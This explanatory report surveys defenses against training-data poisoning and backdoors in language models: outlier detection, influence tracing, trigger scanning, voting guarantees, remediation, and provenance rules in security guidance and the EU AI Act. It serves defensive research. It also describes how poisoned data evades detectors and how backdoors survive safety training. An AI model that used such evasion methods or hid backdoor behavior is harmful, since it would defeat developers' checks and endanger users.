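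A developer who only wants a safe corpus could delete everything the detector flags. That would remove 0.1% of the corpus and leave two or three poisoned documents in it. False alarms matter more to someone who has to prove an attack or trace its source. They may also be concentrated in one kind of unpoisoned text, as they were in technical manuals in FineWeb.

Real detectors can be far less precise. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a language model screening a clean fine-tuning dataset flagged 7.8% of the examples as suspicious. At that rate, it would flag 78 million of a billion clean documents.

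### Outliers in a model's internal representations

A neural network converts each input into lists of numbers, called internal representations. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that backdoors tend to leave a trace there. If a network learns that a small mark means "bird", the mark has a strong effect on the representation, which separates marked pictures from real birds. Their method handles each label separately:

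1. Train a model on the suspect data and take each example's representation from a late layer.
2. Subtract the average representation and find the direction v along which the examples vary most.
3. Give each example the score [(representation − average) · v]².
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model from scratch.

The developer has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples, and the method removes one and a half times that many. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned pictures made the model misclassify about 90% of pictures with the mark. After removal and retraining, the misclassification rate was within 1% of a clean model's.

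The method assumes that clean and poisoned examples form separate groups. Tran and colleagues prove that it can distinguish them if:

‖clean average − poisoned average‖² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

Here σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the examples. The formula requires a gap between the averages of about 11σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned and about 77σ when 0.1% are. The method may work with smaller gaps, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

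An attacker can defeat the method by making the representations of poisoned data closely resemble those of clean data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned pictures that resemble clean pictures in the target category in this way. The researchers put 100 of them into a category and had the detector flag its most unusual 15%. Random flagging would have found about 15 of the 100, but in most tests the detector found none, even though the researchers had given it the category to search.

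Activation clustering, a related method, sorts each label's representations into groups and treats a small, distinct group as suspicious. It fails for the same reason if the poisoned examples don't form a group of their own.

Draganov and colleagues tested activation clustering and spectral signatures against an attack derived from subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary prompts concisely. They removed answers with detectable references to the target, then fine-tuned student models on the rest. The remaining data appeared to teach only brevity, but the student models often named the target when asked for their favourite country, leader or religion. In GPT-4.1 Mini, the attack still succeeded 30–64% of the time after activation clustering and 36–78% after spectral signatures.

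This was a hard test for outlier detection, because every example in these datasets was poisoned and there was no clean majority to compare with. The representations also came from a separate text model rather than the model under attack. It is more worrying that a language model used as a filter caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, even though it was given the target and an exact description of the attack. Paraphrasing every answer weakened the attack but didn't reliably stop it. Simple filters did catch every example of an ordinary backdoor with an odd trigger word, so they are still useful against crude attacks.

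The attack also worked between unrelated model families, so generating training data with an unrelated model protects less than the original subliminal learning experiments suggested. Adding trusted clean data may help more. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which suggests that its success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

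### Tracing bad behaviour back to the data

With influence tracing, a developer starts from a bad output and looks for the training examples behind it. The direct method would be to remove one example, retrain and see what changes. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

change in loss on the output ≈ (1/n) × g_output · H⁻¹ · g_example

Here n is the number of training examples, each g is a gradient of the model's loss, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. H has one row and one column per parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it would have 64 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations for language models.

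Tracing works only if the developer has already seen the bad behaviour and the poisoned examples have an unusually large effect on it. A backdoor hides the behaviour until somebody finds the trigger. Tran and colleagues similarly note that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors, because the model makes no mistakes on typical test examples. When many poisoned documents teach the same thing, each may have little effect, because removing one of 250 would leave 249 to plant the backdoor. An attack like that of Draganov and colleagues, which spreads a faint signal over thousands of examples, might also be hard to trace, although they didn't test this.

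Even a high influence score doesn't prove that an example is poisoned. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but some lacked the property the researchers were looking for. An example may rank highly because it shares some other feature with the output, so a developer who deleted all the top-ranked examples would also delete clean ones.

Chance differences between training runs add uncertainty. *f-INE* (2025) proposes a method that accounts for this randomness. Its tests included a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on data with biased examples about Joe Biden and abortion.

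### Searching a trained model for triggers

A developer can also search the finished model for a trigger, which is useful when someone else trained it and has not shared the data. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² triggers of five tokens.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid this search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. The team, from Microsoft, gave each model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. Backdoored models often responded with examples they had memorised, and they reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner collects 510 such outputs, extracts phrases that recur and ranks each phrase by a weighted sum of three measurements:

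score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal reply

The first term measures the attention from the rest of the prompt to the phrase, the second measures how unpredictable the reply is, and the third measures how probable the model's usual reply remains. A real trigger tends to lower all three. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring phrases changes the model's behaviour.

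The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that wrote insecure code. It often didn't need the exact trigger, because fragments of the trigger also activated the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but one with a 20% false-alarm rate would do the same about 5% of the time. The test is therefore too small to show how many false alarms would come from scanning all the models on a dataset hub.

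The method works only if the trigger is fixed and the model has memorised it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. An attacker could also use a trigger that isn't a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors activated by several fragments scattered through a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model. All the backdoors the scanner was tested on were planted through fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well it would find one planted by 250 documents in a huge pretraining corpus. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check models available only through an online service.

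Triggers based on meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028, are harder to recover. Even knowing what the backdoor did, Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered such triggers only for toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports partial success. For a backdoor triggered by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, its method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, but none of the prompts it found activated the backdoor. Such a result gives an investigator a lead but doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

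Developers can instead question the model and look for odd answers. Draganov and colleagues found that direct questioning flagged their ordinary poisoned models as suspicious in every test, but also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. It worked much less well on models that showed the planted preference only with a trigger.

### What TrojAI found

TrojAI was a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It began work in 2020 and tested detectors from several teams on models they had not seen. "Trojan" is its word for a backdoor. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, the teams settled on two main approaches:

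- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but it weakened as models grew.
- Trigger inversion works backwards to reconstruct the input that activates the backdoor. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models.

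The detectors often became too specialised. One that worked on image classifiers could fail on language models, and many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team.

Clean models also produced false alarms because they had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". Attackers may be able to exploit them like planted triggers, so a false alarm may still reveal a fault worth fixing, even though it doesn't show that anyone poisoned the data.

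The programme also tested whether detectors could find less reliable backdoors. In a round on question answering, most detectors did almost as well as before. In a language-model round, the four best detectors had separated clean and backdoored models perfectly when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their performance varied widely, and the worst of the four did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for a firm estimate, but less reliable triggers still matter because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

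Reese and colleagues say that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models. The Microsoft results are more encouraging, as they include models with up to 14 billion parameters, but cover a narrow set of backdoors. TrojAI didn't evaluate models above 7 billion parameters or try to find poisoned items in a dataset, so its results provide little evidence about detection in a billion-document dataset.

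### A guarantee based on voting

All these detectors can fail against an attack their designers didn't expect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defense with a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned items contain, as long as there are few enough of them. The developer divides the training data into k parts and trains a separate model on each. All k models then classify each new input, and the most common answer becomes the final prediction.

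A hash of each item's content determines its part, so adding one item can't move any others. Inserting or removing an item therefore changes only one part, one model and at most one vote. The number of changes that a result can withstand is:

guaranteed number = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) ÷ 2, rounded down

Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 240, with the other 140 votes spread over other labels. In the worst case, each item added to or removed from the training data moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead of 380 by two. After 190 such changes, both labels have 430 votes. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to withstand 190 changes if the fixed tie-breaking rule favours the original winner, and 189 if it doesn't. Replacing an item counts as one removal and one insertion, so the guarantee covers only about half as many replacements.

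The guarantee applies to each answer separately and is weaker when the vote is closer. It requires that training on the same part of the data always produces the same model, so Levine and Feizi sorted the items and fixed the random seeds.

More parts can give larger guarantees, but they leave each model with less data to learn from. The last column shows how many insertions or removals at least half of the test pictures could withstand while keeping the correct label.

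| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, as over half the answers were wrong |

Fifty pictures are enough for a model to learn digits, but too few for it to learn the objects in CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues' attack used 250 poisoned pictures, far more than the nine changes that the guarantee covers.

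Levine and Feizi got much better results when they assumed that the attacker could change only labels. Each model could then learn from all the pictures but only its own part's labels. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate, and its predictions for half the test pictures could withstand 392 flipped labels. This version suits a developer who trusts the pictures but not the people labelling them.

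A better voting scheme may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this voting method's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible if the paper's conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

### Why voting doesn't work for pretraining

Training a language model takes a huge amount of text, so dividing the corpus would severely weaken each voting model. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a corpus of 260 billion tokens is enough for a 13-billion-parameter model. If the corpus were split into 1,000 equal parts, each part would be enough for a model with only 13 million parameters, which is far too small to be a useful chatbot. The developer would also have to run all 1,000 models for every answer.

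Voting also requires a fixed set of possible answers, but two chatbots can give equally good replies in different words. The models could vote on one token at a time, but then the closest vote in a reply would limit the guarantee for the whole reply. Votes would often be close where many words would fit. With 1,000 models, withstanding 250 inserted documents would require a lead of about 500 votes on every token.

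The method is more practical for a small classifier, such as a spam filter, because its few labels make voting simple and the developer can train many copies. Even then, an attacker who can add unlimited items can add more than any guarantee covers, so the developer also needs to limit how much each source contributes.

### Recovering from an attack

Removing a known backdoor without harming the model remains an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. Their teams could weaken backdoors but couldn't be certain that nothing remained. Earlier research cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues found that safety training failed to remove some backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

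Studies of backdoors that switch a model's output language help explain the difficulty. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun et al., 2026) compared the ten attention heads (small components that relate tokens to one another) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in normal language choice. Depending on the model, about three to six heads were on both lists, so disabling them could also harm normal use. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) found that many internal features that reliably detected the trigger had little control over the language switch, though turning off certain other features suppressed the switch.

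The most dependable remedy is therefore to remove the poisoned examples and retrain from scratch, as Tran and colleagues did. For a large language model, this can be extremely expensive. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) assumes that defenders of text-summarising models can't afford repeated full retraining, and proposes making the model unlearn the poisoned examples instead. Unlearning is cheaper, but the developer still has to find those examples and then check that the behaviour has gone.

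If an investigation traces a few poisoned items to one website, account or supplier, developers can remove everything from that source without identifying every poisoned item. This avoids the base-rate problem but discards some honest data. It works only if each item's source record has survived deduplication, rewriting and merging with other datasets.

If the poison entered during fine-tuning, rolling back to the model from before that stage works well. Rolling back is less useful if the poison entered during pretraining. If 250 poisoned documents are spread randomly through the corpus, the first will appear on average after only 0.4% of training (1 ÷ 251). A later checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, might still be usable, because in the larger models in the gibberish experiments the backdoor began to appear after roughly 100 poisoned documents, which would be about 40% of the way through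 training. But nobody has shown that resuming from such a checkpoint with clean data is safe.

Each remedy depends on records that the developer made before the attack came to light:

| Remedy | Records it needs |
|---|---|
| Retrain without the poison | The exact dataset version, training code and settings, and an identifier for every item |
| Remove a source | The origin of every item, including items that a model rewrote or that came from another dataset |
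| Roll back | Earlier checkpoints with their hashes, and a log of which data the model had seen by each one |
| Unlearn particular examples | The original examples and a copy of the affected model |
| Warn others | A list of the datasets and models built from the poisoned data, and who received them |

Keeping all this takes a lot of storage, and the records need the same protection from tampering as the data itself.

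After any repair, the developer should rerun the prompts that exposed the attack. If nobody knows the trigger, passing ordinary tests is weak evidence that the repair worked, and the developer has to use the records to check that the suspect source contributed nothing to the new model.

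## What do security standards and laws require for training data?

Developers can recover from poisoned data only if they kept good records before the attack, and governments and standards bodies have started to ask for such records. Most of what they have published is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules on training data don't apply until December 2027.

### Advice from security agencies

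US agencies and their partners published version 1.0 of *AI Data Security* in May 2025. It is voluntary, and CISA only "encouraged" federal bodies, defence firms and operators of critical infrastructure to review it (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025).

The advice is most specific about data that an organisation already holds. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend recording every change in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit. They also advise checking the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

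The agencies also want makers of datasets and models to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. This protects buyers from a supplier who hides a known problem, but an honest supplier could still certify a dataset with an undiscovered backdoor.

Some of the agencies' advice fits the evidence poorly. They suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples. That may limit general damage, but later in 2025 Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to create a backdoor. The agencies also treat a sudden change in a model's performance as a likely attack and a slow one as drift, which happens when real-world data comes to differ from the training data. A backdoored model may show neither change until somebody uses the trigger. The agencies also report that attackers could poison as much as 6.5%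 of Wikipedia, although that figure is closer to the chance that a single edit survives into a snapshot.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries published voluntary guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The centre recommends keeping outside data on isolated machines, scanning it for malicious content and poisoning, and moving it to internal systems only after it passes. These steps work better against files that attack the software that loads them than against poisoned text. The centre also advises buyers to write security duties into contracts and to require a bill of materials, which lists an AI system's components.

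The Australian guidance also says joint reporting on AI data security has confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data. If this refers to the 2025 sheet, it overstates the evidence. In that sheet, NSA, CISA and FBI call such attacks "viable threats" and cite research demonstrations, but describe no actual case.

### Catalogues of attacks and existing security standards

NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives each type of attack a code so organisations can describe incidents in the same terms. The Australian Cyber Security Centre matches data poisoning to five of these codes, which distinguish between general damage, targeted errors and backdoors. The Australian guidance also corresponds to the entry on AI supply chain compromise in ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems that the US research non-profit MITRE maintains.

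Both catalogues help a security team check whether it has considered each kind of attack, but neither imposes any duties. NIST's poisoning codes classify attacks by what they do, not where they enter the supply chain. A poisoned forum comment and an altered dataset shard could therefore have the same code, although the controls against them have little in common.

According to OWASP, ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, doesn't explicitly cover the environments in which developers build models. It can protect training data, but only if the organisation lists that data as an asset. A data seller could therefore hold an ISO 27001 certificate without having considered its training data, so a buyer should ask whether that data is listed. ISO 27002, a companion set of controls, recommends separating development from live systems. OWASP considers this only a partial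 fit for machine learning, where sensitive data is kept in development, because ordinary software usually keeps it in the live system.

### ETSI's requirements

The European standards organisation ETSI sets the most detailed record-keeping rules in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It requires developers who train on public data to document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of each scraped page, and the date and time of collection. ETSI says developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. With these records, they can check whether a reported attack reached their datasets.

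Developers must also check and clean data again whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback. If they let outside programs use the model, they must guard against attacks through that connection, for example by limiting how fast anyone can send requests.

The ETSI standard requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share, but doesn't explicitly require the same for datasets. It also isn't designed for academics who build systems only for research. This leaves a gap, because companies often train on datasets that researchers made.

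ETSI's AI security standard builds on earlier British and US guidelines and a UK government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but companies have to follow it only if a law or contract requires it. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, so following the standard probably won't be enough to show compliance with the AI Act.

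### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test these systems. Providers' data management must cover where the data came from and how they collected, labelled, cleaned and combined it. They must also look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

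Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data. The article names data poisoning but prescribes no particular measure. Because it refers to unauthorised outsiders, it is unclear how far the article covers a dishonest labeller who has permission to handle the data.

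These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and a year later to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. According to the law firm Freshfields, the technical standards that providers need to demonstrate compliance would not have been ready in time. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

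The amending law also reduced the number of products covered. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent website's guide to the changes, AI used only for purposes such as convenience or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Article 10 might therefore not apply to such systems, whatever data their makers used.

### What makers of general-purpose models must disclose

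Makers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Omnibus left these in place. Article 53 requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's template, they have to name large public datasets, describe their licensed data in general terms, and state whether they trained on users' data or on the output of other models. They must also list the web domains that supplied the most content, normally the top 10% of those they scraped. The EU's AI Office can ask for more detailed documentation on where the data came from and how the maker selected it.

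The public summary helps copyright holders more than security teams. If an attacker takes over a large website, outsiders can check the summary to see whether a developer used that site. But the summary may not list a small site, which an attacker could buy cheaply. A hostile commenter can also use the summary to choose which large sites to post on.

A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model may know its own fine-tuning data well, but it depends on documentation for information about the base model's training data.

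### Building a provenance record

A developer can meet most of these documentation requirements with a provenance record in three parts. A dataset description covers the data's contents, purpose and limits. A signed statement for each processing step records the hashes of the data before and after, the software used, and the person or organisation responsible. A bill of materials lists the datasets, base model and software used to make a finished product.

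Suppose a developer collects car-repair questions from a forum to fine-tune a chatbot. The record might look like this, with each hash shortened to four characters:

| Part of the record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset description | Car-repair questions, version 3. 40,000 English posts for fine-tuning. Anyone can register on the forum. |
| Statement on collection | Output a41c. Crawler version 2.3, 4 March 2026. Address and time stored for each post. Signed by the crawling team. |
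| Statement on filtering | Input a41c, output 7be0. Filter script revision 19. Signed by the data engineers. |
| Statement on labelling | Input 7be0, output d952. Instructions version 4, three votes per post. Signed by the labelling vendor. |
| Bill of materials | Repair chatbot 1.0. Dataset d952, base model 3f08, training software version 5.1. |

The output hash of each step must match the input hash of the next. If an intruder replaces the filtered file before it reaches the vendor, the input hash in the vendor's statement will not be 7be0, so the developer knows the file changed between filtering and labelling. If the forum later reports that one account posted dangerous advice, the developer can search for the addresses of those posts and use the bill of materials to find which chatbot was trained on them.

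An auditor can also run the same filter on a41c and confirm that it produces 7be0. Labelling is harder to repeat, because new workers would label some posts differently. Training is also harder to repeat. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that two runs of the same procedure on the same machines can produce different models. They propose using hashes to check the repeatable steps and relying on statements about the procedure only for training itself. Secure processors could make those statements harder to forge by certifying which software ran, but this doesn't yet work at the scale of the largest training runs.

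### Tools and how many people use them

Tools exist for each part of the record. Dataset hubs let publishers attach a description, often called a dataset card. In ordinary software, the in-toto system produces signed statements about each step of a build, and the SLSA framework defines levels of assurance for them. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for bills of materials, can list datasets as well as software. Experiment trackers such as MLflow record the data and settings behind each training run. For pictures and other media, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend content credentials, which attach a protected history of origin and edits to the file.

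These tools don't yet work together. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that dataset cards and bills of materials describe individual items without connecting them. A developer tracing a bad dataset through several organisations still has to match the documents by hand. Developers also have to start tracking early, because they can't reconstruct a training run's history by repeating the run.

There is little evidence that many people keep such records. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study that found provenance information on Hugging Face was widely incomplete and rarely signed. That study examined models, and practice may have improved since. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for bills of materials that list datasets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to require AI bills of materials, but describes them as still emerging.

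Suppliers have reasons to disclose as little as possible. A licence may forbid disclosure, the training method may be a trade secret, and a detailed record could help someone sue. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest signed claims that establish one property and keep the rest private. A data seller could, for example, certify that a collection contains nothing from any site on a list of propaganda outlets without naming its own sources. The buyer would still have to trust whoever signed the claim.

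### Which entry points the documents cover

The table shows the main advice or duty in each document for each entry point.

| Entry point | *AI Data Security* | Australian guidance | ETSI standard | AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web pages | Trust content that appears on many sites | Quarantine, test, avoid unknown sources | Record source, address and time | Document origin |
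| Address lists and snapshots | Hashes, repeat checks, random or delayed snapshots | Hashes | Record source, address and time | Document origin |
| Hubs and sellers | Certificates from suppliers | Contracts, bills of materials | Risk assessment of suppliers | Document origin |
| Human labellers | Sign preference data | A brief warning about inaccurate labels | Nothing specific | Document how labelling was done |
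| User feedback | Same security as training data | Regular tests of models that keep learning | Repeat the checks after each revision | Reduce biased feedback loops |
| Machine labelling | Nothing specific | Prefer real data to generated data | Nothing specific | Document how labelling was done |
| Storage and loading | Signed ledger, access limits, a check before each run | Hashes and signatures | Version control, separate environments | General duty to counter poisoning |

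The agencies' advice is most specific about storage and signing, where organisations can apply methods they already use to protect other files. Their advice on lists of web addresses draws directly on the attacks that Carlini and colleagues measured.

For open web content, the NSA, CISA and the FBI say they can't prescribe precise filtering methods and call the work "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that can't vet web-crawled data to avoid it until better ways of establishing trust exist. But many of those organisations use a language model trained on the web by someone else, so they remain exposed even if they never download a crawl. The agencies recommend asking the model's maker for evidence that its filters work.

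The four documents give machine labelling the least attention. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a model may mistake part of poisoned data for an instruction, but doesn't discuss how this could produce false labels. It prefers real data over generated data because it wants to avoid bias. None of the documents covers labelling rules that share a corrupted source.

### Origin is not correctness

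A common objection to documentation duties is that they establish where data came from but not whether it is correct. In the example record, dangerous advice posted before the crawl would pass every check. Cesarano and Monperrus similarly note that an attacker who controls the training computers can produce valid provenance for a poisoned run. A company might also complete the paperwork without examining the data.

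The objection is right about prevention, but ETSI asks for these records mainly so that developers can investigate a reported attack. At about 100 bytes for each address and time, a log for a billion documents would take roughly 100 gigabytes, and storing it would cost very little compared with retraining a large model. The log is most useful when the poison came from a single known site. If an attacker spread 250 comments over 250 sites, an investigator would need to know most of those addresses already to find them by searching the log.

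Article 10 requires data to be as free of errors as possible, not just documented. The provider of a system that reads medical scans can check for errors by having a second doctor re-read a sample. Nobody can check a billion web documents this way. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, however, and does not directly cover the general-purpose models trained on such collections.
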